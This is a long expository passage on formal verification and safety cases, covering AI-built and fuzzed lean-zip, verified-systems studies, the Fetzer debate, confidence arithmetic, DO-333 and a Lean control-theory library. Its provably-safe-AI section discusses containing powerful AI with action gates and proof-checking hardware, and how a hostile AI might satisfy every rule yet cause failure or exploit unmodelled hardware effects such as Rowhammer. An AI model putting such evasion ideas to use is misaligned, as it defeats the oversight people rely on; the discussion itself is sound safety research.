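Delay can do more damage. With $c = 1.5$, the model gives $x_{k+1} = -0.5\,x_k$, so the deviation halves at every step. If each measurement arrives one step late, the device instead follows

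$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 1.5\,x_{k-1} .$$

After two readings of 1, the deviations are −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75 and 3.625, and the swings keep growing by about 22 per cent per step on average. No fixed $w$ covers this error, because the error grows with the swings. The engineer needs a new model whose state includes the last two deviations.

The program and the computer are also part of the system. A compiler can mistranslate the controller's code, and a processor or memory chip can fail. Paulson (2025) observes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that programmers usually assume the compiler, the operating system and the hardware work. He adds that each assumption needs some kind of support, though not necessarily a formal proof.

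An assumption that holds for one machine can also fail for its successor. *Verification of Embedded Software* (Cousot and Cousot, 2001) describes the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket. To limit the load on the guidance computer, engineers had left some number conversions unprotected, reasoning that physical limits would keep the values small. But early in its flight Ariane 5 reached a much higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4, so a value overflowed and the computer shut down. The engineers' reasoning was informal, but a machine-checked proof that assumed the same limits would not have prevented the failure.

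Sometimes a model omits an influence because its designers didn't think of it. In an early critique of program verification, Smith recalls a missile-warning system that reported an attack because its radar had picked up reflections from the moon. People are also hard to model, since an operator may enter the target temperature in Fahrenheit, silence an alarm, or connect a more powerful heater.

### A verified compression library

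A theorem about a program can still leave a lot out, as a test in 2026 shows, even though software is not exposed to draughts. In February, De Moura (2026) complained in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that AI was rewriting the world's software and nobody was formally verifying the result. An experiment at the Lean FRO suggested a remedy. According to ClawdBytes' *When AI writes the software, who verifies it* (2026), Kim Morrison had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean with minimal human guidance. Ten AI agents built the resulting library, lean-zip, and proved theorems about it.

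One of the main theorems is that compressing any data shorter than $2^{30}$ bytes (about a gigabyte) at any compression level, and then decompressing the result, returns the original data.

The theorem does not cover larger inputs, or compressed files from elsewhere, which may be corrupt or malicious. It sets no limit on time or memory. It also doesn't require compression to make anything smaller, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. Other theorems about lean-zip address some of these gaps, including the decoding of the standard DEFLATE format.

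*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post by the blogger kirancodes, describes Claude's attempt to break the library. Kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of mutated inputs to detect crashes. They ran the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. Claude also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib.

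None of this exposed a memory fault, such as reading past the end of an array, in lean-zip's own code. This is probably largely because the Lean language rules out most such faults, even in code without proofs. The library's ZIP archive parser, which has no theorems proved about it, had no memory fault of its own either.

Claude did find two bugs. One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store an array of $n$ bytes, the runtime requests $24 + n$ bytes, but it computes this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around to zero at $2^{64}$. For $n = 2^{64} - 1$ the sum comes out as 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may write far more than that into them. A 156-byte ZIP file that declares an enormous size can trigger the overflow. Every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had the bug. It was not in the kernel, so it gives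 no reason to doubt the round-trip theorem, but the theorem does not protect users whose programs run on that runtime.

The other bug was in the archive parser, which tried to reserve as much memory as a ZIP file's declared size, so a tiny file claiming to hold several exabytes crashed the program. The ordinary `unzip` tool first compares the declared size with the actual file. The word "verified" is easily applied too broadly, even in the blog post, which describes the archive code as part of "purely the verified code" although it also says that nobody ever verified the archive parser.

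### Older studies of verified software

Earlier studies found bugs in similar places. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Two of them, Verdi and Chapar, had proofs in Coq, and the third, IronFleet, used a verification language called Dafny. The study found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

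Many of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the outside world. Verdi relied on each client's request reaching the server in one piece, although networks often split messages. It also deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. In another case, a function from verified Coq code ran out of stack memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not cover memory use.

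One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of its code so that the server no longer discarded duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this omission and that their definition of consistency didn't require the server to discard duplicates. Users might still have expected a verified server to prevent a duplicate request from, for example, making a bank transfer go through twice.

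The researchers spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols themselves and found none, although mature unverified systems had many. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected to this comparison. He wanted to know which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources, and a comparison with unverified systems cannot answer that. Three prototypes are also too few to generalise from with much confidence, but CompCert and lean-zip show the same pattern.

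Developers of verified software therefore continue to test it. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that his team still tests seL4, an operating system kernel with a full correctness proof. They test code that the proof assumes to be correct, configurations that it doesn't cover, timing, and whether the interface does what its designers intended. Tests can't replace a proof, because a program may work for years and then fail on one unusual input.

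### Proving theorems about the code itself

Engineers can narrow the gap by proving theorems about the program they run instead of a separate description of it. Antithesis, which sells software testing, discusses Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*. Raft has a formal specification, but its implementations still have bugs because programmers write the code separately and make their own assumptions.

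*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) starts from production cryptographic code written in Rust. A tool translates the code into Lean, and AI provers help show that the translation meets a mathematical specification. This removes the risk of modelling the program incorrectly by hand. The translator, the Rust compiler and the processor remain in the trusted base.

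Even such tools cannot look inside some operations. Lean's developers describe Anneal, which lets programmers write Lean specifications in the comments of Rust code. When Anneal cannot look inside an operation, the programmer states as an axiom what the operation needs and guarantees. The axiom may be false, but a tester can at least see what to test.

### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that a proof cannot guarantee what a machine will do, even in theory. He reasoned that people can prove theorems about algorithms because algorithms are logical structures, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and people can learn how physical processes behave only from experience, which never gives certainty. He was arguing against the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that one could in principle deduce all the consequences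 of executing a program from its text.

In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, ten researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) accused Fetzer of attacking a parody, saying the field had never promised absolute guarantees about hardware. They added that his reasoning would count equally against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Dijkstra had made such promises. He denied having called verification useless and said he had argued only that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance.

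The research group RVS offered a counterexample to Fetzer's claim of impossibility, using the specification "not both P and not-P". Every behaviour of every machine satisfies this specification, so anyone can prove that the microprocessor in a fridge does. This refutes the claim as Fetzer worded it, but it doesn't help a safety engineer, because a specification that allows every behaviour excludes no harmful ones.

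Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, uses the term "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models, and thinks that people who work in program verification sometimes commit it. But there is a gap between the model and the thing wherever people apply mathematics. A theorem about a bridge is also about a model, and engineers trust it as far as they have evidence that the model fits. Barwise thinks models of computers fit better than average, because people designed the machines and know how they work.

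Fetzer was right that a theorem alone cannot establish a fact about a machine. A theorem is still useful because it can replace a question about infinitely many runs with a question about a few assumptions. For lean-zip, those assumptions include a correct runtime, which an engineer can test.

### The dispute over provably safe AI

Barwise's defence relies on having a good model. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to extend proofs to powerful AI and to the world around it, where good models are much harder to find. In their plan, neural networks discover useful algorithms, and AI then rewrites these as ordinary code that carries a proof of its own compliance. Special hardware checks the proof and refuses to run anything without one. However intelligent an AI becomes, they argue, it cannot do what is provably impossible. The plan has four premises:

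- People can write down formally what the system must never do.
- Engineers can model the relevant physical, digital and social systems precisely.
- AI will be able to write the code and find the proofs.
- Hardware can enforce the rules.

Tegmark and Omohundro leave the requirements to humans, with help from AI. They postpone goals like "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with simpler ones, such as preventing anyone from logging in to a computer without valid credentials. A rule like that concerns only the system itself. It is much harder to specify that a program never harms anything else, for example by sending harmless-looking requests that together trigger an unknown bug in somebody's database. The specification would have to describe every system the program might contact.

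In 2024, Andrew Dickson mainly criticized the premise about models. When NASA's engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, their guarantee covered only the code, not the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions. Dickson thinks the threats people fear most from AI are far harder to model than a landing. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data about the body's initial state, which nobody can collect.

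Omohundro answered that a synthesiser could refuse any DNA sequence that lacks a regulator's digital signature, and that he wasn't proposing to prove DNA harmless. The theorem would be about signatures, which are easy to model, and biologists would decide what to sign. He also pointed out that a proof doesn't always need a simulation. For example, one can prove that the energy of a weight on an ideal spring stays constant, which bounds its motion forever. Lyapunov functions bound motion in a similar way. A critic replied that complex neural networks probably have no such simple invariants. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, but thought that engineers could still restrict what they can do.

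He also argued that engineering already has reliable models. Bridges last for decades because engineers follow well-tested rules, and Lean could check that an AI's design obeys them. Another participant objected that these rules work for designers who want the bridge to stand, but that a designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that satisfies every rule and still fails. This seems the strongest objection to using existing engineering rules against a hostile AI. Omohundro accepted that current practice wouldn't withstand such an adversary and called for more detailed models.

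The evidence so far supports Tegmark and Omohundro's premise that AI can find proofs. For example, AI agents wrote both lean-zip and the proofs about it. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he doubted that it would supply the models those proofs need before it became dangerous itself, and faster theorem proving doesn't resolve that doubt.

The premise about hardware raises the same problem as Fetzer's argument. Dickson asks how anyone would know that their machine is the one the proof describes, with no manufacturing defects or hidden circuits. A person using a chatbot over the internet cannot even inspect the machine. Omohundro himself gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until neighbouring bits flip, which can let it extract secret keys. In the usual digital model of a memory chip, reading one cell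 never changes another, so a proof based on that model would miss the attack. Omohundro concludes that engineers also need a model of the electrical effects, but the next attack may exploit something that model omits.

Omohundro also claimed that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property a system has must have a proof. This is a mistake, because the theorem guarantees proofs only of statements that hold in every structure satisfying the axioms, and some safe programs cannot be proved safe in a given theory.

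### Safety claims that survive

Dickson's objection defeats unconditional promises about the physical world, but it barely weakens narrower claims that state their assumptions. In each row below, a proof supports the narrower claim, and the rest of the case needs other evidence.

| Broad claim | Narrower claim that a proof can support | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The room stays within 1 degree of its target | It does if $a = 0.9$, it starts within 1 degree, and no disturbance exceeds 0.1 | Measurements of the heater, the sensor and the draughts |
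| The library never loses a user's data | Decompression recovers any data under a gigabyte that the library compressed | Tests of the runtime, the disk and the file handling |
| The synthesiser never makes a pathogen | Its control program starts no synthesis without a valid signature | Expert review of sequences, protection of the keys, inspection of the machine |
| The AI agent never causes harm | Its program can act only through a gate that rejects unlisted actions | Reasons to think that the listed actions are harmless, even in combination |

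In the last two rows, unlike the others, somebody may be trying to break the assumptions. The room theorem already allows for an opponent who chooses every disturbance, as long as none exceeds 0.1. Weather records can help show that draughts stay within that limit, but not that a saboteur with a heater would.

A machine can also monitor some assumptions while it runs. The room controller can compute $x_{k+1} - 0.9\,x_k$ from its measurements at each step and raise an alarm if the result exceeds 0.1, with some allowance for sensor error. The alarm comes only after the disturbance has acted, so the engineer needs a margin. Suppose the danger begins beyond 2 degrees and the room has stayed within 1. Even a single disturbance of 1.1 then takes it no further than $0.9 + 1.1 = 2$, so the controller has one step to switch to a backup.

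## How much a proof should raise confidence in a safety claim

In a safety case, an assessor has to combine the proof with the other evidence and decide whether the total is good enough. One way to do this is to write the argument as a chain of three links:

- The steps of the proof are valid.
- The statement is faithful.
- The model fits the real system.

If all three links hold, the safety claim is true, so the probability that it is false is at most the sum of the links' separate probabilities of failure, even if the links tend to fail together. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) defines the doubt in a claim as one minus the confidence in it, so the doubt in the safety claim is at most the sum of the doubts in the links.

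Here is the sum with invented figures:

| Link | Doubt with a prose proof | Doubt with a machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| The steps are valid | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| The statement is faithful | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The model fits | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 0.22 | 0.121 |

The machine check removes almost all of the doubt about the proof's steps, but less than half of the total doubt. Doubt about the model makes up 83 per cent of what remains. A flawless checker would lower the total only to 0.12, whereas halving the doubt about the model through measurement would lower it to 0.071.

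Formalisation can also increase doubt about the statement, since most engineers find code harder to read than prose. If that doubt rose from 0.02 to 0.119, the machine check would give no net gain in confidence. An unreviewed AI translation could cause an increase that large.

The sum is a conservative estimate, because a claim can be true even if the argument for it is faulty. For example, the pendulum theorem was true despite the mistakes in its published proof.

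Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend adding doubts as a general method. In a large safety case the doubts add up, so confidence in the top claim always comes out very low, whatever the argument. They still think the method suits some arguments, and a short chain in which every link is necessary seems to be one of them. If the links fail independently, an assessor can multiply the confidences instead, but this hardly changes the result when the doubts are small. In the table, the total doubts would be 0.206 and 0.119.

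The choice of method matters more when the doubts are large. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The claim depends on detecting a novel cyber attack (48 per cent confidence), then revising the safety case (81 per cent), then taking the system offline (56 per cent). The doubts add up to more than 1, so their sum cannot guarantee any confidence in the claim. Each confidence figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying the figures is correct here and gives 22 per cent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) conjectures that high confidence would be very hard to reach even in the individual claims of such a case, particularly those about the future.

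Bloomfield and Rushby accept some critics' objection that numbers like these can give a false sense of precision. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals. But words can mislead too, and planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. The figures are most useful for comparing options, such as whether to spend the next month on the proof or on the sensors.

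### What tests, proofs and certificates establish

Kang and Kim use two kinds of logical statement to explain why tests can't replace the proof and why some doubt remains even after a machine check. A $\Sigma_1$ statement is a claim that at least one object passes a check that a computer can always finish, so a single example establishes it. A $\Pi_1$ statement is a claim that every object passes such a check, so examples can't establish it unless they are known to cover every case.

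Let $\mathsf{Viol}(P, x, s)$ mean that program $P$, given input $x$, does something forbidden within $s$ steps. A computer can decide this by running $P$ for $s$ steps. The safety claim is then the $\Pi_1$ statement

$$\mathsf{Safe}(P):\quad \forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathsf{Viol}(P, x, s).$$

A passed test establishes this statement for only one input and one number of steps. A proof establishes the whole statement, relative to the theory it uses. A certificate, meaning a record that a checker accepted a proof, establishes that a proof exists, provided that the checker accepts only genuine proofs. One genuine proof is enough to establish that, because "This statement has a proof" is $\Sigma_1$.

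A stronger AI model finds more harmful inputs, but a search that finds none still doesn't prove a program safe. Suppose the model proposes inputs, a computer tries them, and the search stops after some computable number of attempts. Any violation it finds shows that the program is unsafe. But Kang and Kim prove, under mild assumptions, that every such search reports "none found" for infinitely many unsafe programs.

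Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state. But $n$ bits of memory can have $2^n$ states, and at 300 bits that is already more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The proof still depends on the consistency of its theory, $T$. Suppose $T$ proves $\mathsf{Safe}(P)$, but $P$ does something forbidden on input $x_0$ within $s_0$ steps. That run is a finite calculation that $T$ can reproduce, so $T$ also proves $\mathsf{Viol}(P, x_0, s_0)$. This contradicts $\mathsf{Safe}(P)$, so $T$ is inconsistent. So if $T$ is consistent and proves $\mathsf{Safe}(P)$, then $\mathsf{Safe}(P)$ is true.

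"$T$ is consistent" is another $\Pi_1$ statement, and by Gödel's theorem any proof of it rests on further assumptions. Kang and Kim still consider this a good exchange, because proofs replace a separate unproved claim about all runs of each new program with one shared unproved claim, the consistency of $T$, which logicians have studied for a century.

The consistency of a theory guarantees the truth of only the $\Pi_1$ statements it proves. The textbook definition of stability has the form "for every ε there is a δ", which is not $\Pi_1$, so concluding that a stability theorem is true because it has been proved requires the stronger assumption that the theory proves only true statements.

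Testing without a proof can justify high confidence in a claim about how often a system fails. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of a protection system that handles 4,603 test demands without a failure. If the tests represent real use, this supports 99 per cent confidence that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Kang and Kim treat assurance as all or nothing, and compare a system that has passed every test but has no proof to a lucky guesser, which is too harsh for claims of this kind.

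### The probability that a component is perfect

Tests measure how often a component fails, while a proof is evidence that it never does. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) combine the two kinds of evidence in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They call a component perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it is in use. A valid proof of correctness is a reason to assign a lower probability to imperfection, but not zero, because the specification may be wrong.

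Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it has no faults. The secondary system is much simpler.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex system, A, fails on a given demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple one, B, is imperfect. The reactor stays on when it should shut down only if both systems fail, which requires B to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Then

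$$P(\text{both fail on a demand}) \le p_A \times p_B .$$

Multiplying is justified because whether B is imperfect is a permanent fact about B, and knowing it doesn't change the probability that A will fail on this particular demand. Multiplying two ordinary failure rates would be wrong, because some demands are hard for both systems. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands will generally fail together more than once in a million.

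Assessors also have to allow for causes that affect both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby add a term $C$ for this. They suggest $C = 10^{-5}$, $p_A = 10^{-3}$ and $p_B = 10^{-2}$ as plausible, conservative values, which give

$$10^{-5} + 10^{-3}\times 10^{-2} = 2\times 10^{-5}.$$

If a machine-checked proof reduces $p_B$ to $10^{-4}$, the lowest value they describe as credible, the total falls by about half, to $1.01\times 10^{-5}$. Further work on the proof would gain almost nothing because, as in the chain, the proof doesn't affect the largest remaining term. British assessors often refuse to accept any figure below about $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ for a whole system, because they always have some doubt about such shared causes.

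The formula also suggests using a proof on the simple component, B, when someone is attacking the system. An attacker who can make A fail at will raises $p_A$ to 1, and the bound becomes $C + p_B$. The defence then depends on B, which is also easier to verify than A. For an AI agent, B might be the gate that rejects unlisted actions.

### Arguments with more than one leg

A safety case can also support one claim with several separate arguments, called legs, each with its own evidence and assumptions. If one leg fails, another can still support the claim, whereas every step in a single chain of reasoning has to hold.

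Bloomfield and Littlewood work through an example in which the claim is that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The argument has two legs, a proof that the program meets its specification and a set of tests. They put the doubt about whether the specification is right at 0.1, so the proof leg gives 90 per cent confidence. For the testing leg, they put the doubt about whether the tests represent real use at 0.1, and the statistical doubt if they do at another 0.1. The total doubt for this leg is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, which gives 81 per cent confidence. If the two legs' assumptions fail independently, the combined doubt is $0.1 \times 0.19 = 0.019$, so confidence rises to 98.1 per cent.

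But the legs may share an assumption. Testers need an oracle, a person or program that decides whether each test result is correct. If the same engineers misread the requirements and then wrote both the specification and the oracle, both legs can fail. Suppose that whenever the specification is wrong, the testing assumption has an even chance of being wrong too. The doubt becomes $0.1 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1) = 0.055$, nearly three times the earlier figure. If the assumptions always fail together, the doubt is 0.1, and testing adds no confidence beyond what the proof gives. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest that assessors who can't justify independence take the confidence from the stronger leg alone, as a cautious fallback.

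The proof and testing legs can also conflict. A single relevant failure in testing refutes a proof leg's claim that there are no faults of that kind. The testing leg may still hold, because one failure alongside 6,635 successes supports the one-in-1,000 claim with 99 per cent confidence.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a probabilistic model to study a safety argument with two legs, testing and verification, when the doubts about each are linked. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut doubt to a third of its earlier level. In other cases, adding a completely successful second leg reduced confidence in the safety claim.

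An invented example shows how this can happen. Like their model, it assumes that any program passes verification against a wrong specification. Suppose 900 of 1,000 programs have a correct specification. Of these, 450 meet the reliability target and pass their tests, but only 9 of the 450 are perfect and also pass verification. The other 100 programs have a wrong specification and a test oracle with the same mistake, so they all pass both their tests and verification, although 60 of them miss the target. Those 60 make up 11 per cent of the 550 programs that pass their tests, but 55 per cent of the 109 that also pass verification.

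When perfect programs are rare, a successful verification may mean that the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens with real systems. It is probably less common there than in the example, because a program will often fail to meet a wrong specification too. Still, if a proof succeeds for a complicated program that nobody expected to be flawless, an assessor should reread the specification.

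### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation has rules for treating proofs as evidence. Software on commercial aircraft has to satisfy a standard called DO-178C, and RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, covers proofs. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* explains that manufacturers no longer have to justify formal methods as an "alternative method". Manufacturers who use proofs can leave out certain tests, but the rules don't give a figure for how much a proof should raise confidence.

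By special agreement with the authorities, Airbus has replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. An engineer writes in logic what each function should do, and a tool tries to prove that the code does it (Moy and Ledinot, 2013, *Testing or Formal Verification*). Airbus still tests how the parts work together, including their timing and interaction with the hardware.

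In return for this credit, manufacturers have to support every link in the chain. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described the main conditions in 2010, while they were helping to draft the supplement:

| Link | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|
| The steps are valid | Justify that the method is sound, so that it never declares a property true when it may be false |
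| The statement is faithful | Show by review or analysis that the formal statement is a conservative version of the informal requirement |
| The model fits | Justify every assumption, for example about the range of input data, and show that properties proved for the source code also hold for the compiled program |

A proof covers every case of a requirement, but it can't reveal that someone forgot a requirement. Testers look for such gaps by measuring which parts of the code their tests have run. This measure makes no sense for a proof, so DO-333 substitutes four checks. Engineers have to show that they verified each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, that data flows only where it should, and that no code lacks a requirement. The last check requires review or another non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods can't detect every missing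 requirement.

Brown and colleagues also wrote that testing the compiled program would always be mandatory. Under the rules, a proof is thus one source of evidence among several, even when it replaces a particular set of tests. DO-333 recognises theorem proving as a formal method, so a proof in Lean or Coq could in principle count toward certification. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller show what such evidence might look like for a flight guidance system, though they don't present it as a complete certification.

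### Whether a proof attracts too much trust

"A computer has checked the proof that this system is safe" sounds final. People who hear it may mistake the doubt about the proof's steps, 0.001 in the invented table, for the doubt about the whole claim, which could be as high as 0.121. They may also neglect the other links. If the team skips some measurements because the proof reassured it, and the doubt about the model rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the sum rises to 0.221, slightly worse than with the prose proof.

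Experience with software gives this objection some support. Bloomfield and Littlewood wrote in 2004 that attempts to prove systems perfect by formal verification had largely failed, and that the consensus was not to believe such claims for even modestly complex systems.

Kang and Kim reply that a proof moves the risk instead of eliminating it, and that anyone relying on the proof has to know where the risk has moved, because the next failure will come from there. Another reply, based on Littlewood and Rushby's approach, is to claim only a high probability of perfection, and only for a component simple enough to justify that claim.

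The objection is a good reason to publish a proof with its exact statement and assumptions. But it doesn't favor prose arguments, which leave the same doubts about the statement and the model and add a larger one about the steps. Neither side offers measurements of how often engineers overestimate a proof, but a safety case can make this less likely by listing the doubts about the statement, the model and the steps separately. For example, an assessor who sees 0.001 for the steps and 0.10 for the model will know to ask about the model.

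## Building control theory inside a proof assistant

The Lean proof of `stays_inside` needed only real numbers, absolute values and induction, which Mathlib already contained. Lyapunov's theorem, that a resting point with a Lyapunov function is stable, needs much more. To state and prove it in Lean, an author needs definitions of "run" and "stable", a proof that the equation $\dot x = f(x)$ has runs, and many lemmas about continuity and limits. If the library lacks any of these, the author has to supply them first.

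In *Formalization of Lyapunov's second method for stability*, a thread on the Lean community's chat, Hoang (2024) asked whether Mathlib contained Lyapunov's theorem. Another user replied that it probably didn't, because Mathlib had little about differential equations or dynamical systems.

Even the word "run" needs care. A run has no past at its starting time, so the usual two-sided derivative may not exist there. Textbooks often skip over this, but a formal library has to pick a convention:

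- Yin and Kudryashov (2026), in *Integral Curves and Flows on Banach Manifolds in Lean*, use a derivative relative to the time interval, which can be one-sided at the ends.
- Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover*, require the equation to hold only after the start, and the run to be continuous at the start.
- Cohen and Rouhling, in their Coq proof of LaSalle's principle, extended each run to negative times by the formula $x(-t) = 2x(0) - x(t)$, which gives it a two-sided derivative at 0.

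A theorem about runs defined by one convention doesn't apply to runs defined by another until somebody proves a conversion. Affeldt and colleagues had to prove such a conversion to reuse Cohen and Rouhling's work. Good definitions also take several attempts. *existence of local flows* (Yin, 2025) describes rewriting one definition many times as new uses for it came up.

### Stability without distances

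Doll and Shames published their Lean library for control theory in July 2026. Its two main parts cover Lyapunov stability and feedback between components. The textbook definition of stability uses two distances, δ to limit where runs start and ε to limit how far they may go. Doll and Shames wanted one definition that would also cover sets of states, so they replaced distances with filters.

A filter is a collection of sets that obeys three rules:

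- The whole space is in the collection.
- If a set is in the collection, so is every larger set.
- If two sets are in the collection, so is their overlap.

The important example is the collection of neighbourhoods of a point. On the number line, a neighbourhood of 0 is any set that contains an interval $(-r, r)$ for some positive $r$. The intervals $(-0.1, 0.1)$ and $[-1, 5]$ qualify, but $[0, 1]$ doesn't because it contains nothing to the left of 0.

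Let $\Phi(t, x)$ be the state at time $t$ of the run that starts at $x$. A filter is stable if, for every set $S$ in it, there is a set $S'$ in it such that runs starting in $S'$ stay in $S$. In Lean, with some names changed, the definition reads:

```lean
import Mathlib

def FilterStable {ι X : Type*} (F : Filter X)
    (Φ : ι → X → X) (times : Set ι) : Prop :=
  ∀ S ∈ F, ∃ S' ∈ F, ∀ x ∈ S', ∀ t ∈ times, Φ t x ∈ S
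```

For the neighbourhoods of a single point, this is the textbook definition. Given ε, let $S$ be the ball of radius ε around the point. The set $S'$ is also a neighbourhood, so it contains a ball of some radius δ, and runs that start in that ball stay within ε of the point. The converse works the same way, because every neighbourhood contains a ball.

The filter definition also applies to a set $K$ of states, where a neighbourhood of $K$ is a set that contains an open set around all of $K$. For example, when a robot arm repeats a circular motion, no point on the circle is a resting point, but an engineer still wants runs that start near the circle to stay near it.

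If $K$ is compact (in ordinary space, closed and bounded), this again matches the ε-δ version, with distance to $K$ in place of distance to a point. The two can differ for unbounded sets. For example, a neighbourhood of a straight line in the plane can narrow towards zero width along the line, so that no strip of constant width around the line fits inside it.

### Lyapunov's theorem for sets

Doll and Shames's theorem concerns a set $K$ of states, a real-valued function $V$ of the state, and a map Φ with $\Phi(t_0, x) = x$ at the starting time $t_0$. It has four conditions:

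1. $V$ is continuous.
2. $V$ is never negative, and it is zero exactly on $K$.
3. Along every run, $V$ never increases.
4. For some $\delta_0 > 0$, the set of states with $V \le \delta_0$ is compact.

The conclusion is that $K$ is stable from $t_0$ onwards.

The proof works with the sublevel sets $S_\delta = \{x : V(x) \le \delta\}$. Each $S_\delta$ with $\delta > 0$ is a neighbourhood of $K$, because $V$ is continuous and zero on $K$. The main step is to show that every neighbourhood $S$ of $K$ contains some $S_\delta$.

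Suppose $S$ contains none of them. Then for every $n$ there is a state $a_n$ outside $S$ with $V(a_n) \le 1/(n+1)$. From some $n$ onwards, these states lie in the compact set from condition 4, so a subsequence converges. By continuity, $V$ is zero at the limit, so the limit is in $K$. Since $S$ is a neighbourhood of $K$, it must contain the later terms of the subsequence, which contradicts the choice of $a_n$ outside $S$.

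Given $S$, we can choose an $S_\delta$ inside it. A run that starts in $S_\delta$ has $V \le \delta$ at the start and, by condition 3, at all later times. It therefore stays in $S_\delta$, and so in $S$.

Only this last step involves Φ, and it doesn't require Φ to be continuous or to come from a differential equation. Time can be any ordered set, so the theorem covers systems that move in discrete steps. It also covers hybrid systems, such as a bouncing ball, which combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. The ball's velocity jumps at every bounce, but its energy never increases, so energy can serve as $V$ and the state of rest on the floor is stable.

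Condition 4 matters more once jumps are allowed. Consider a system that replaces $x$ by $1/x$ at every step and leaves 0 alone, and let

$$V(x) = \frac{x^2}{1 + x^4}.$$

This function has the same value at $x$ and $1/x$, so it never increases along a run. It is also continuous, and zero only at 0. Yet a run that starts at 0.001 jumps to 1,000, so 0 isn't stable. Condition 4 excludes this example because $V$ is also small for huge $x$, so none of its sublevel sets with $\delta > 0$ is bounded.

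The textbook theorem for differential equations doesn't need this condition, because a continuous run can't move away from the resting point without crossing a small sphere around it, and $V$ has a positive minimum on that sphere. Affeldt and colleagues proved this version in Coq, using the intermediate value theorem. Each version therefore covers cases that the other doesn't.

Doll and Shames's version also assumes that the starting state and the time determine a single state. A system with an unknown disturbance has many possible runs from the same starting state, so it doesn't fit this assumption directly. They mention an alternative that uses set-valued maps.

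### The small-gain theorem

Engineers often analyse a large system by studying its components separately and then considering the effect of connecting them. The small-gain theorem covers the second step for two components in a feedback loop.

A component $G$ turns an input signal $u$ into an output signal $G(u)$. Write $\|u\|_t$ for the size of $u$ up to time $t$. Size can mean, for example, the peak value or the square root of the total energy. The component has finite gain if there are constants γ and β such that

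$$\|G(u)\|_t \le \gamma\,\|u\|_t + \beta$$

for every input $u$ and every time $t$. The gain γ limits how much the component amplifies its input, and the bias β allows for some output even without input. Two components in series, with gains $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, have a combined gain of at most $\gamma_1\gamma_2$.

In a feedback loop, each component's output contributes to the other's input. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are signals from outside, the inputs $u_1$ and $u_2$ satisfy

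$$u_1 = e_1 - G_2(u_2), \qquad u_2 = e_2 + G_1(u_1).$$

The finite gains give two inequalities:

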